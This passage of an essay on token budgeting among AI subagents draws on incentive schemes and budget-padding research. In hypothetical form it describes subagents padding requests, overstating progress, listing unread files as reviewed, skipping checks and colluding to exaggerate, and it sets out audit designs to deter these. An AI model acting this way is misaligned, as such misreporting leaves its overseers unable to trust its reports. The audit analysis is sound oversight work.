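Proportional scaling has one advantage when subagents start subagents of their own. Novikov describes a theorem that middle layers can pass on only the total of the requests below them without changing the grants that result once everyone has adjusted. Under the uniform rule, passing on only the total can change the grants. Suppose three subagents each need 50,000 tokens, the budget is 90,000, and two of them work under a coordinator. If the coordinator submits one request for 100,000, the uniform rule gives it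 45,000 and the third subagent 45,000, so the coordinator's two subagents get 22,500 each. If the coordinator submits the two requests separately, all three subagents get 30,000.

### Charging for requests

Few subordinates know exactly how much they will need. A subagent that expects to need between 10,000 and 50,000 tokens, and loses nothing by holding spare tokens, has no reason to request fewer than 50,000. A charge on requests can give it a reason to request fewer.

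Weitzman's *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) analysed a scheme of this kind. Soviet planners had traditionally set an enterprise's target and paid a bonus for meeting it, which gave managers a reason to understate what they could produce. From 1971, a reform let the enterprise choose its own target. The planners first announced a tentative target and bonus. The enterprise could then raise the target, and its bonus rose by β for each unit added. At the end of the period, the enterprise received a further α for each unit produced above its chosen target or lost γ for each unit below it.

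If α < β < γ, an enterprise that knows what its output will be does best to announce it exactly. It earns α instead of β on the extra unit if its target is one unit too low, and it gains β but loses γ if the target is one unit too high.

When output is uncertain, the enterprise weighs the same amounts by their chances. Let P be the chance that output will reach the target. Raising the target by one unit brings in β. It costs α if output exceeds the target, since one unit fewer then counts as a surplus, and γ if output falls short. The best target is the one at which gain and expected loss are equal:

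β = αP + γ(1 − P), so P = (γ − β) / (γ − α)

The enterprise therefore reports a quantile, a figure that the outcome has a fixed chance of reaching. The Soviet rules set α at least 30% below β and γ at least 30% above it. When both gaps are exactly 30%, P is one half and the enterprise reports its median output.

Weitzman pointed out that a government could use the same scheme to get honest cost estimates from contractors. An orchestrator can apply it to tokens by deducting p points from a subagent for each token requested and q points for each token used beyond the request, with q larger than p and no points returned for unused tokens. The subagent loses p points by requesting one more token, but saves q points if the work overruns. It should therefore raise its request until the chance of an overrun has fallen to p/q.

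If p is 1, q is 5 and the need is equally likely to be anywhere from 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, the best request is 42,000 tokens, which leaves a 20% chance of an overrun. The expected overrun is then 800 tokens, so the subagent's expected charge is 42,000 + 5 × 800 = 46,000 points. If it requested 30,000 tokens, its average need, the expected overrun would rise to 5,000 tokens and the expected charge to 55,000 points. Requesting 50,000 tokens would rule out an overrun, but the charge would be 50,000 points.

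An orchestrator has to recognize that an honest request for 42,000 tokens is 12,000 above the average need. For ten independent tasks of this kind, the requests would total 420,000 tokens, but the tasks would use 300,000 on average. A shared reserve of about 331,000 would be enough four times out of five, because tasks that need little would offset tasks that need a lot.

The prices should reflect what tokens are worth to the orchestrator. In Weitzman's account, β should match the value of a unit promised in advance, α the value of an unexpected extra unit, and γ the loss from an unexpected shortfall of one unit. For tokens, p would be the value of a reserved token in another task, and q the loss from having to find one at short notice. *The U.S. Versus the Soviet Incentive Models* (Hildebrandt, 1976) showed that the enterprise faces the same problem as a shop deciding how much stock to hold.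 The subagent loses p for each reserved token it doesn't use and an extra q − p for each token it is short.

A subordinate that dislikes risk will ask for more than 42,000, while one that can avoid an overrun by working harder may ask for less. Suppose the subagent can cut its token use through extra effort, and each token saved this way is as undesirable to it as losing 2.5 points. It will make that effort rather than lose 5 points per token of overrun, so 2.5 replaces q in the formula and its best request falls to 34,000. Weitzman considered such effort useful because it made targets more reliable, but the model assumed a fixed mix of products. A subagent might save tokens by skipping checks, in which case the charge would encourage silent abandonment.

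The ratchet effect also remains a problem. The Soviet reform weakened it by fixing the terms for five years at a time, although Weitzman did not know whether planners would keep to them. An orchestrator could similarly fix its charges for a batch of tasks before the first one starts.

The scheme has a more basic limit when several subordinates compete for one resource. In Weitzman's model, the enterprise's inputs don't depend on the target it announces. If reports decide who gets a shared resource, a division can gain by reporting whatever brings it more. *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting* (Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes, 2006) credits *Soviet Success Indicators and Evaluation of Divisional Management* (Loeb and Magat, 1978) with the proof that such schemes fail in this case. To give each division a reason to report truthfully, its charge has to depend on what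 the others lose.

### Paying for the cost to others

Suppose the orchestrator has one block of 20,000 tokens left to give to a single subagent. The block is worth 50 points to the security subagent, 30 to the test subagent and 10 to the documentation subagent. If the block is free, each subagent has a reason to exaggerate the block's value. Under a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, the orchestrator gives the block to the subagent that reports the highest value and charges that subagent for the value the others lose as a result.

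With honest reports, the security subagent gets the block. If the security subagent were absent, the test subagent would gain 30 from the block, so the security subagent is charged 30 and has a net gain of 20. Reporting 40 or 100 instead of 50 would not change that charge, and reporting less than 30 would lose it the block. The test subagent could win the block by reporting 60, but it would then be charged 50 for something worth 30 to it.

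The same argument covers any division of the budget. Let vᵢ(x) be the value of division x to subagent i. The orchestrator chooses the division with the highest total reported value and charges subagent i

(the others' highest possible total value) − (the others' total value under the chosen division)

Both amounts come from the others' reports. After paying, subagent i is left with vᵢ(x) plus the others' reported value under x, minus an amount it can't affect. Subagent i therefore does best when the orchestrator maximises the sum of i's true value and the others' reported values, which it does if i reports honestly.

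*Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm* (Groves and Loeb, 1979) adapted the idea to company divisions. Each manager's evaluation starts from the profit the division actually made. If the manager's report changed head office's decision, head office subtracts the loss this caused the other divisions, based on their reports. An orchestrator that copied this would have to measure what each subagent actually achieved. If it took that figure from the subagent's final report, the subagent could raise its score by overstating its progress, even if its original request was honest.

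Subordinates can also defeat these rules by cooperating. In the example, the test subagent could report a value of 10 instead of 30. It would lose nothing, since it doesn't get the block either way, but the security subagent's charge would fall from 30 to 10.

In the version that Arnold and colleagues study, managers gain by exaggerating together. Each manager earns a tenth of their own division's actual profit plus a tenth of the profit the other division reported. In one case with two equally productive divisions, both managers earn 8.4 points if they report honestly and 10.2 if both claim the highest possible productivity. In theory, this collusion is unstable, because a manager who reports honestly while the other exaggerates earns 10.8. In laboratory experiments, however, people who could talk beforehand did collude.

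A simpler alternative is to pay everyone a share of the overall result. *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* notes that honesty is a best choice under profit sharing if the others are honest too and managers don't mind effort. Under a Groves rule, honesty is best whatever the others report, while profit sharing allows other stable outcomes. In the model that Arnold and colleagues use, the split between two divisions depends only on the difference between their reported productivities, so it remains efficient if both overstate by the same amount. If one overstates by more than the other, it gets too much. Subagents that run on the same model and exaggerate by the same amount would do little harm under such a rule, but the orchestrator couldn't use their reports to judge whether the whole job justified its budget.

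### Auditing reports

The rules so far deal mainly with requests made before the work. For a report on finished work, the orchestrator can use an audit, a check against evidence that the reporter doesn't control. Let g be what a subordinate gains from a false report that goes undetected, F what it loses if an audit exposes the report, and a the chance of an audit. A false report doesn't pay if

(1 − a)g ≤ aF, which means a ≥ g / (g + F)

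In the earlier security review, the subagent could save 24,000 tokens by leaving 15 of its 50 files unread and listing them as reviewed. If it values each thousand tokens saved at one point, g is 24. With a penalty of 96 points, the orchestrator has to audit at least 24/120, or 20%, of reports to deter this. If it audited only 1%, the penalty would have to be 99 times the gain.

An audit need not cover the whole report. If the orchestrator checks five of the 50 files at random against the transcript, it has an 85% chance of picking at least one of the 15 unread files. It then has to audit about 24% of reports to bring the overall chance of detection to 20%. If checking a file takes 1,600 tokens, auditing uses an average of about 1,900 tokens per report, compared with 80,000 for the review itself. If the harness records which files a subagent opened, code can check all 50 with very little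 compute, though the record doesn't show whether the subagent examined them carefully.

The audit rate must also be high enough to deter the most tempting lie. A subagent that read none of the files would save 80,000 tokens, so with the same penalty the orchestrator would have to audit 45% of reports. The orchestrator could keep the rate at 20% by raising the penalty to 320 points. It could also reward subagents whose reports pass an audit. A reward of R points reduces the required rate to g / (g + F + R), so a 40-point reward would lower the original rate from 20% to 15%.

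When subordinates agree to exaggerate together, deterring them can require a higher audit rate. In the two-manager example, joint exaggeration raises each manager's earnings from 8.4 points to 10.2. If an exposed manager forfeits all earnings for the round, the audit rate must be at least 1.8/10.2, or about 18%, to remove the gain. Arnold and colleagues used a rate of 10%. They calculate that under these audits, managers who always claimed the highest productivity would average 9.06 points a round, against 8.45 for honest ones.

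Economists study such checks under the name costly state verification. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models income whose size only its owner knows unless someone pays to verify it. This can explain why so many loans are simple debts, where the borrower owes a fixed sum and the lender has to investigate only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay. Townsend also showed that checking such claims at random can be better for everyone than always checking them.

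An orchestrator should therefore concentrate its audits on reports that a dishonest subagent would want to make. If reports of "done" earn a reward and reports of "partial" earn nothing, the orchestrator can accept "partial" without checking. If "partial" brings the subagent more tokens, the orchestrator has to check those reports too.

The orchestrator also has to carry out the audits it announces. If the threat of an audit works, every report is honest and each audit only confirms what the orchestrator has already read. An orchestrator that decided case by case would then skip the audits to save tokens, and a subagent that expected this would have no reason to be honest. The harness can avoid this problem by using code to select reports at random and run the checks, regardless of what the orchestrator would prefer.

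### A currency the subordinate acts on

The uniform rule needs no currency, because the only thing a subordinate gains or loses is the grant. Rules that use payments need a currency that subordinates value. Groves and Loeb assume that managers act to maximise their evaluation and leave shirking out of the model. In the general theory that Novikov surveys, a subordinate's welfare is the value it gets from the decision minus the payment. The penalty F in the audit condition depends on the same assumption, since an audit does not deter a subordinate that is indifferent to losing points.

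Points must also matter enough to the subordinate relative to whatever else it values. If the subagent values only points, doubling both charges leaves its best request at 42,000 tokens. But if it also values each unused token at half a point, it will accept an overrun chance of only (1 − 0.5) / (5 − 0.5), or 11%, and request about 45,600. If it values an unused token at more than one point, it gains more from each extra token it requests than it loses to the charge, so it will request as many as it can get.

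For an employee, the currency is usually money. For an AI subagent, it could be a training score, if training has made the model's reports depend on the charges. It could also be points that the prompt tells the subagent to maximise. Tokens could serve too, but deducting them from a later budget matters only to a subagent that persists and acts to protect that budget. Deducting them from the current budget takes away tokens that the work may need. Writing "each requested token costs one point" in a prompt creates a charge in the economist's sense only if the subagent requests less because of it. Researchers have begun to test such rules on language models and disagree about whether any such rule can make a model's reports truthful.

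## Laboratory experiments on padded budgets

The models above predict what a subordinate would do if it cared only about its own gain. To test how closely people match this prediction, accounting researchers have had students play the subordinate and earn real money from slack. Most participants pad, but usually by less than the models predict. The amount also depends on details that don't affect their own payoffs, such as whether a colleague shares the slack or whether the report is in dollars or pounds of steel.

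### Cost reports and production targets

Most of these experiments take one of two forms. In a cost experiment, a participant plays a division manager who knows exactly what a project will cost and asks headquarters for money to cover it. Headquarters knows only the range of possible costs. In the simplest version, it pays any request within that range and never learns the true cost, and the manager keeps whatever the project doesn't need. For example, *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting* (Church, Hannan and Kuang, 2012) drew costs between 4,000 and 6,000 units of a play currency that participants later exchanged for dollars.

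Slack here is the reported cost minus the actual cost. Researchers often turn it into an honesty score:

honesty = 1 − (reported cost − actual cost) / (highest possible report − actual cost)

An accurate report scores 1 and the largest possible exaggeration scores 0. If a subagent needed 30,000 tokens and asked for 40,000 when it could get up to 50,000, its slack would be 10,000 tokens and its score would be 0.5.

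In a production experiment, the participant promises in advance how much to produce. Accountants call this promise a budget too, but "target" is clearer. A bonus for beating the target gives participants a reason to promise less than they expect to produce. Slack is expected output minus the target, divided by expected output, so someone who expects to produce six units and promises four has 33% slack. Since the lowest possible target is zero, 33% slack is equivalent to an honesty score of 0.67.

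### Partial honesty

Later experiments on cost reporting followed a 2001 design by Evans, Hannan, Krishnan and Moser. A participant who wanted only money would always have reported the highest possible cost, but Church and colleagues recount that participants often reported less. Hobson, Mellon and Stevens add in *Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack* (2011) that participants did not lie more when lying paid more.

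Many of these reports were partial lies, which neither a purely selfish person nor a strictly honest one would tell. *The effects of measurement basis and slack benefits on honesty* (Church, Kuang and Liu, 2019) argues that managers stop partway because each further dollar is worth a little less to them and each further exaggeration feels a little worse.

A participant might also take less slack out of generosity toward the person playing headquarters, rather than out of honesty. Both the 2012 and the 2019 experiments removed this motive by making headquarters hypothetical. Average honesty was then between 0.07 and 0.26 in every condition but one, meaning that participants took between 74% and 93% of the available slack. Participants were still a little honest even though lying cost nobody in the room any money.

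### Paying for accurate targets

Early production experiments examined the causes of low targets. Young (1985) studied private information and risk aversion. Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988) studied private information together with a truth-inducing pay scheme.

Participants in several early experiments built in little slack even when the pay scheme rewarded it. Schatzberg and Stevens (2008), in *Public and Private Forms of Opportunism within the Organization*, suggest that these participants had too little practice to learn what the scheme rewarded. In the 2008 experiment, participants who could set any target averaged 82% slack in their first ten rounds in that role and 91% in their next ten. The rise could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the targets also became more alike.

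Schatzberg and Stevens also gave participants a personality test that measured their willingness to take risks. With other differences held constant, their statistical model predicts 15 percentage points more slack for someone at the cautious end of the scale than for someone at the adventurous end.

Hobson and colleagues give the clearest figures on how pay affects slack. They analysed an experiment that Stevens had run with 104 students on accounting courses. The students converted numbers into letters in three-minute rounds and set a target before each round. Half of them received a flat $1.35 a round plus five cents for each unit above the target, so a target of zero paid best. The other half were paid under a version of the Soviet scheme that Weitzman analysed. They earned ten cents for each unit in the target and five cents for each unit above it, and lost fifteen cents for each unit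 they fell short. In the fifth and last round, slack averaged 41% under the first scheme and 4% under the second.

The truth-inducing scheme therefore removed about nine-tenths of the slack. This is one of the most reliably replicated findings. But even the students on flat pay and a bonus took less than half of the slack they could have. The instructions had asked them to set their targets at the output they expected, and many nearly did, although it cost them money.

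### The power to reject a budget

A superior can refuse requests that look too generous without redesigning the pay scheme. Schatzberg and Stevens tested this with 96 MBA students, who worked in pairs for at least 40 rounds, half as producer and half as manager. The producer set a target and privately chose high or low effort. High effort raised expected output from six units to eight but cost the producer an extra 15 cents. The producer earned 60 cents a round plus five cents for each unit above the target. The manager earned 20 cents for each unit produced, minus the producer's pay.

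The manager had to accept any target in half of the sessions and could reject it in the other half. After a rejection, both received 50 cents for the round. The option to reject cut slack by about half, from 82–91% to 38–40%. Managers rejected about a third of all targets.

If both sides had been purely selfish, producers would have chosen low effort and a target of four units, the lowest that left the manager no worse off than rejecting it. That would be 33% slack, so managers accepted slightly more than they had to. Schatzberg and Stevens explain this as an exchange of favours, in which managers tolerated slack and producers worked harder in return. Managers who allowed more slack did tend to forecast high effort. Slack was higher when the same two people stayed together for a series of rounds than when partners changed every round (43% against 35%), but producers also chose low effort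 less often (58% against 70%).

By their calculation, the exchange raised the manager's expected pay from 50 cents to 59 without costing the producer anything. The 50 cents is a prediction for selfish players, not a result from another group. The 59 cents also includes the choices producers made in rounds that the manager rejected, when both actually received 50 cents.

The power to reject targets had much less effect on producers' effort, which managers couldn't see. Producers chose low effort about 67% of the time when managers had to accept every target and 64% when they could refuse, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Managers earned a bonus for each correct forecast of effort, yet only 59% of their forecasts were right, compared with about 66% if they had forecast low effort every time.

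### Excuses for padding

Slack often benefits others besides the one who requests it, as when a coordinator requests tokens for its own subagents or a manager's staff share a bonus. Church and colleagues tested the effect of sharing slack in 2012 with 87 managers, each paired with an assistant who had no say in the budget report. Some managers kept all the slack, and others split it equally with the assistant. The researchers adjusted the exchange rate so that a given exaggeration earned the manager the same dollar amount either way.

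Managers who shared the slack were less honest, with an average score of 0.10 against 0.19 for those who did not. The evidence for this difference is modest, because it is statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.04). It made no difference whether the assistant could see both the true cost and the report.

In a follow-up, 23 more managers could choose to keep either 50% or 80% of the slack. They took the larger share in 78% of cases, and they padded about as much as the managers who had to split it equally. These results count against generosity as the explanation. Church and colleagues conclude that the other person's share served as an excuse, since managers could tell themselves that the lie helped someone else.

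This excuse should fail if the colleague doesn't want money gained by inflating the report. In a second experiment, 45 assistants first stated how far they thought the manager should inflate the report. Managers who learned that their assistant wanted an honest report scored 0.62, compared with 0.23 for those whose assistant favoured inflating it and 0.25 for those who heard nothing. The groups had only 14 to 16 managers each, but the effect was large, even though managers were free to ignore the assistant's preference.

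The unit used in a report can also affect honesty. In a 2019 experiment, Church and colleagues had 81 students request steel for a factory. The true need was between 1,000 and 1,500 pounds, and everyone knew that steel cost a dollar a pound. Some students reported in pounds and others in dollars, and all kept 10% of the slack. When the students received their share in cash, honesty averaged 0.26 for reports in pounds and 0.07 for reports in dollars. The researchers attribute the difference to dollar figures drawing managers' attention to personal gain.

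Other students received their share as counters, which they exchanged for the same number of dollars in another room. Their honesty averaged 0.12 whether they reported in pounds or dollars. Counters thus lowered honesty among those who reported in pounds, perhaps because a lie feels less serious when the reward isn't yet money. Honesty was already low among those who reported in dollars, and counters did not lower it further.

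### Competition for scarce capital

In most of these experiments, one person's request doesn't reduce the money available to others. When managers compete for the same money, they have more reason to pad their requests if larger requests bring larger shares, as under proportional scaling, and less reason if the lowest request wins.

Brüggen and Luft (2011) studied misreporting by managers who compete for capital. Padding was risky in this setting because superiors could reject a report and, as Church and colleagues point out, an inflated report benefited the manager only if the superior accepted it.

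Contests over status can have the opposite effect. Batt (2025), in *Empirical Budgeting Research in Accounting Journals*, reviews an experiment by Brown and colleagues (2014) in which managers reported less honestly when they knew they would be ranked. An orchestrator that publishes a ranking of its subagents' results would create a contest over status, even if it had tokens to spare.

### Whether incentives weaken a norm of honesty

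A truth-inducing scheme could also teach people to treat honesty as a matter of pay. Hobson and colleagues looked for signs of this in the questionnaire after the target-setting experiment. Students rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that it would have been unethical to set a target well below their forecast. The average rating was 4.81 among students whose pay rewarded slack and 3.83 among those whose pay rewarded accuracy. In the first group, 65% agreed, compared with 35% in the second.

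The students who padded most were therefore in the group that judged padding more harshly. The second group probably understood that the company wanted honest targets, because they agreed even more strongly than the first group that it did. Hobson and colleagues argue that people notice a moral question when they lose something by being honest, and that a scheme that makes honesty profitable keeps them from noticing it.

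This is evidence that pay changes how people judge slack, but it doesn't show that incentives erode a norm. The researchers didn't ask the students for their views beforehand, and they didn't withdraw the truth-inducing scheme to see whether its users then padded more than people who had never worked under it.

In the group whose pay rewarded slack, the quarter of students who condemned padding most strongly had average slack of 5.6%, almost as low as under the truth-inducing scheme, while the quarter who condemned it least had 61.8%. Hobson and colleagues suggest that firms with honest staff may not need truth-inducing pay. But the students gave their ratings after setting their targets, so some who had padded may have judged padding less harshly to excuse themselves.

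A superior's power to reject budgets may also weaken the norm of honesty. Rankin, Schwartz and Young (2008) asked some participants to state their costs as fact, so that padding meant lying, and asked others only to propose a budget. Requiring a factual statement reduced padding by about a quarter when subordinates had the final say. It had almost no effect when a superior could reject the budget, perhaps because participants then thought about what the superior would accept instead of what was true.

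But in later experiments that Batt also reviews, Douthit and Stevens (2015) found that honesty still reduced slack when the superior could reject budget requests, as long as subordinates didn't know what the superior earned. When they do know, a budget request looks more like a negotiation over how to split the money.

Differences in setting may also explain the gap between two of the results above. Participants whose pay rewarded low targets reached 91% slack in Schatzberg and Stevens's experiment and 41% in Stevens's own. Hobson and colleagues note that the instructions in the first experiment never asked for honest targets and that both sides could see how the money was divided. Participants in the first experiment also had more rounds to learn, and they saw other people's slack whenever they played the manager, so no single difference accounts for the gap.

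In the wider literature, private information tends to increase slack and concern for fairness tends to reduce it, while findings on the effect of ethical concern are mixed. The evidence comes from a narrow group of people. Of the 59 budgeting studies that Batt collected from leading accounting journals, nine were mainly about slack, and seven of those were experiments in the United States. Many slack experiments use students, who can lose only a few dollars and whose careers are not at stake.

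### Which results could apply to subagents

The managers forecast effort poorly only because they saw output and not effort. In Schatzberg and Stevens's experiment, low effort produced ten units a third of the time and high effort did so two-thirds of the time. Producers chose low effort about twice as often, so an output of ten was about equally likely to have come from either. An orchestrator that sees only results has the same problem, whatever its subagents are inclined to do. But it can avoid the problem more easily than the managers could, because the harness can record what a subagent did.

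Rejection and truth-inducing pay worked largely because participants wanted cash, but some of their effect would survive without that motive. An orchestrator that refuses large requests limits how many tokens padding can waste, even if its subagents never learn to ask for less. The favours that managers and producers exchanged are more difficult to reproduce with agents, because a subagent would have to respond to a generous grant by working harder.

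Partial honesty, the excuse of a shared benefit and the effect of a colleague's wishes depend on norms that participants brought with them. A language model might have learned similar habits from human writing, or training might have made it more or less honest than these students. The human scores are a poor guide to how honest a model will be, because they vary even among people. Managers who shared slack with an assistant whose wishes they didn't know scored 0.09 at one university in Atlanta and 0.25 at another, where they made one report instead of six.

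The experiments are more useful as a guide to what to vary in tests on AI agents, such as whether a subagent requests tokens or dollars, whether it asks for itself or for a group, and whether its prompt states that the other agents want an accurate figure.

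## Evidence from real organisations on spending, forecasts and status reports

Researchers can measure budget padding exactly in a laboratory because they set the true cost of each project. In a working organisation nobody knows the true cost, but real budgets and careers are at stake. Most of the evidence on spending comes from governments, which publish their accounts. Only three of the 59 studies of private firms' budgeting in Batt's review relied on archival data.

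### The year-end surge

US federal agencies lose most of the money they have not committed by 30 September, when the fiscal year ends. Liebman and Mahoney's model of expiring budgets predicts a rush of spending at the end of the year, and they tested this on 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies committed 8.7% of the year's spending in the last week, 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year.

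The surge was largest for purchases whose timing agencies could choose. The last week accounted for 28.6% of spending on new buildings and 18.4% of spending on furniture, but only 2.9% of spending on aircraft and 0.7% of spending on fuel. The law generally forbids agencies to buy next year's fuel with this year's money.

Liebman and Mahoney found that, for contracts under $100,000, the share of annual spending that fell on the last day of the fiscal year was about 75% higher in the Pacific time zone than in the Eastern. This fits what a former procurement officer on the West Coast told them. At 9 p.m. every 30 September, when the fiscal year had just ended on the East Coast, someone there would call to ask whether the officer could use some money in the three hours left.

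Other year-end events could also cause spending spikes, so Eichenauer's *December Fever in Public Finance* uses differences in when countries' fiscal years end to separate the effects. Daily records of payments by 27 countries to the World Bank from 2002 to 2013 indicate that the end of the fiscal year itself causes the spikes.

Spending can spike at the end of a budget year without being wasteful. Balakrishnan, Soderstrom and West (2007), in *Spending Patterns with Lapsing Budgets*, studied 31 US Army hospitals over five years. Administrators appeared to stock up on medicines and other supplies before their budgets expired, then spent less at the start of the next year. According to Newswise's *Study of army hospitals shows increased but not unwise end-of-year spending*, spending was $5.6 million in November, stayed between $6.1 million and $6.9 million a month after that, and rose to $7.7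 million in September. Balakrishnan said the managers "were not burning through money on things like furniture or computers".

The drop after each spike was larger than the spike, which Balakrishnan and colleagues interpret as managers building a reserve and releasing it as the year became less uncertain. This is the precautionary saving in Liebman and Mahoney's model. The reserve would count as hoarding only if someone else could have done more good with the money in the meantime, and a hospital's accounts don't show whether anyone could have.

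### The quality of late purchases

Liebman and Mahoney examined 686 major federal IT projects, worth $130 billion, to find out whether money spent late in the fiscal year bought less. Each project had a rating from 0 to 10 on a government website, based on its costs, its schedule and the judgement of the agency's chief information officer. Projects rated below 4 accounted for 48.7% of the money in projects that began in the last week of a fiscal year, compared with 8.6% for the rest of the year.

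A few very large projects account for much of this gap. If every project counts equally, the shares are 10.6% and 5.7%. *Use it or lose it* (2017), the American Economic Association's summary of the published article, reports 25.79% and 3.04% as the shares of projects with the lowest ratings, but these are shares of spending. The shares of projects are 8.5% and 2.9%. After Liebman and Mahoney adjusted for year, agency and type of project, last-week projects had 5.6 times the odds of a lower rating when weighted by spending, and 1.8 times the odds when unweighted.

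Late projects still scored about a point lower when Liebman and Mahoney compared projects from the same contracting office, which suggests the gap doesn't arise only because the least capable offices leave their contracts until last. Haste may have contributed. In the wider contract data, the share of spending on competitive contracts that attracted only one bid was 1.7 percentage points higher in the last week, from a base of about 20%.

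However, the drop in quality came entirely from the chief information officers' judgements. Year-end projects did not have significantly worse cost or schedule ratings. Liebman and Mahoney point out that agencies can make a project look on schedule again by resetting a missed milestone, so the officers may have noticed failures that the other two ratings did not reflect. But the finding then depends on officials' opinions.

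A later study, *Year-End Federal Spending and Government Waste* (Fichtner and Albanese, 2018), did not find the drop in 208 federal IT projects from 2014 to 2017. Chief information officers rated the 57 projects that began in the last month of a fiscal year 4.11 out of 5 on average, slightly better than the 3.90 for the others, and those 57 projects had no clear tendency to run over time or budget. The test was simpler, with no adjustment for agency or type of project, and it looked at the last month instead of the last week. Even so, the evidence that deadlines cause a surge in spending is much stronger than the evidence that the extra money goes to worse projects.

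### Carrying money over

If the deadline causes the surge, letting agencies keep unspent money should shrink it. Since 1992, the US Department of Justice has had special authority to move some unspent money into a fund for IT and related projects, where the money can be used for up to five years. Liebman and Mahoney compared the department's IT spending with its other spending, and with both kinds of spending at other agencies.

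| Share of spending in the last week of the year | IT | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 3.4% | 9.3% |
| Other agencies | 12.1% | 8.5% |

At other agencies, the share of spending in the last week was 3.6 percentage points higher for IT than for everything else. At the Department of Justice, it was 5.9 points lower, a difference of 9.5 points. The department's other spending surged as usual, so a general habit of careful budgeting probably does not explain the difference. Almost nothing can be concluded about quality, because only one of the department's 15 rated projects began in the last week, though it had the department's highest rating.

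Liebman and Mahoney also fitted their model to the federal data and simulated other rules. In these simulations, full carry-over would let Congress cut an agency's budget by 13% and still get the same value from its spending. Among much weaker rules, a one-month grace period would achieve 41% of this gain, a two-year budget 64%, and a four-month grace period 90%.

Carry-over achieves nothing if Congress subtracts every saved dollar from the next grant. In the simulations, though, a 25% chance that Congress will leave the savings alone is enough to produce more than half of the gain.

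Governments have adopted the idea in limited form. Canada lets its agencies carry over up to 5% of their budgets, and the Commission on PPBE Reform (2024), which reviewed US defence budgeting, recommended the same limit for military personnel and operating funds. The Department of Defense's *FY2026 PPBE Reform Activities* includes a proposal for two-year operating funds. Still, expiry dates can force an agency to finish a purchase it would otherwise keep postponing.

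### Low forecasts in public works

An agency with an expiring budget tries to use up money it already has, whereas the promoter of a new railway must first get the money, and a low forecast helps. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the forecast and actual construction costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion in total. They used the forecast available when the government or company decided to build, and adjusted for inflation.

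Actual costs exceeded the forecast in 86% of projects. The average overrun was 28% across all projects, 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years.

An overrun doesn't show how much a project needed. Plans can change after approval, as they did for a light railway in Los Angeles that gained safer crossings, better pavements and new fences. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that promoters often leave out such foreseeable items to win approval. Builders may also spend more than they need once the money is available. Some forecasters have said they keep their figures low to discourage this waste and save public money.

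### Optimism or misstatement

Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that lying explains the pattern better than error does. They argued that honest mistakes would include overestimates as well as underestimates, and that forecasters making such mistakes would have learned from decades of overruns.

The main rival explanation is the planning fallacy, a term the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979. People tend to forecast from the details of their plan and neglect how similar plans turned out. They picture each step going well, so they underestimate the work even when they gain nothing from a low estimate. This bias pushes forecasts in one direction, so one-sided errors do not rule it out.

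The argument from learning is stronger. Flyvbjerg and colleagues find it implausible that a whole profession stayed honestly over-optimistic for 70 years without learning from its mistakes. But forecasters learn only if they find out how their forecasts turned out, and a railway may open long after its forecaster has changed jobs.

Selection can also produce overruns, even if every forecaster is honest and unbiased. Suppose three tasks each need 50,000 tokens, and each subagent's estimate is equally likely to be 40,000, 50,000 or 60,000. If the orchestrator funds only the task with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be 40,000 about 70% of the time and about 43,300 on average, so most funded tasks will overrun. Governments are more likely to build projects that look cheap, so a sample of completed projects has been selected in a similar way.

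Interviews offer the most direct evidence of intent. The planning researcher Martin Wachs spoke to officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American public transport projects. Many told him they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors and get projects started. One planner had repeatedly lowered the forecast costs and raised the forecast passenger numbers for a local politician. But Wachs studied only a few projects and described most of the evidence as circumstantial. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say their own data don't prove that lying is the main cause of bad forecasts, and they propose interviewing forecasters from a large number of projects. *From Nobel Prize to project management*, a later paper by Flyvbjerg, discusses both optimism and strategic misrepresentation as causes.

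To separate optimism from deliberate lowballing, a researcher would need to know what forecasters believed as well as what they submitted. Internal drafts could reveal this, and so could private forecasts that earn a bonus for accuracy. Someone who lowballs to win approval would give a higher figure in private, while an optimist would repeat the low one. Showing forecasters the record of past overruns should improve an optimist's forecasts more than a liar's, because the liar already expects the overrun.

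Forecast bias may also depend on what is at stake. Flyvbjerg and colleagues speculate that road forecasts are less biased than rail forecasts because American states receive most of their highway money by formula, whereas rail projects compete for grants. That pattern is consistent with deliberate lowballing, but tunnels and railways may also be harder to forecast than roads.

A researcher can give an AI agent the same task a hundred times and vary only whether a low estimate will win approval, an experiment nobody can run on the planning of a real railway.

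### Biased status reports

Status reports are harder to check than forecasts because they describe unfinished work, so researchers have surveyed the people who write them. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, surveyed software project managers and found that they biased their reports 60% of the time. The bias was twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. Surveys let researchers ask about intent, which spending records don't show, but the results depend on managers remembering and admitting what they did.

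Bad news can also fail to reach superiors because nobody reports it. *The reluctance to report bad news on troubled software projects* (Smith and Keil, 2003) treats reporting as a series of steps. An employee who notices a problem has to decide that it should be reported, accept personal responsibility for reporting it, and be willing to do so. A superior who hears nothing can't tell which step failed, or whether there was a problem at all.

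McEntire recounts two cases, only one of which involved deliberate misreporting. Middle managers at Nokia, the Finnish phone maker, knew that its Symbian software was failing but sent optimistic reports anyway, according to research by Vuori and Huy (2016). In the other case, engineers saw damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on flights before the loss of Challenger in 1986. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that each successful launch with such damage made the next one seem more acceptable. A report can therefore understate a danger without anyone meaning to deceive. Researchers picked both cases because they ended badly, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common either problem is.

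Failing projects can keep receiving money when bad news doesn't reach the people funding them. In *Why Software Projects Escalate*, Keil, Mann and Rai (2000) surveyed information systems auditors and estimated from their answers that 30% to 40% of information systems projects show some escalation, meaning continued commitment to a failing course of action. Some of these projects may have continued because of the soft budget constraint, where finishing a bad project costs less than the result is worth. Auditors who know how a project ended may also see warning signs that were unclear at the time.

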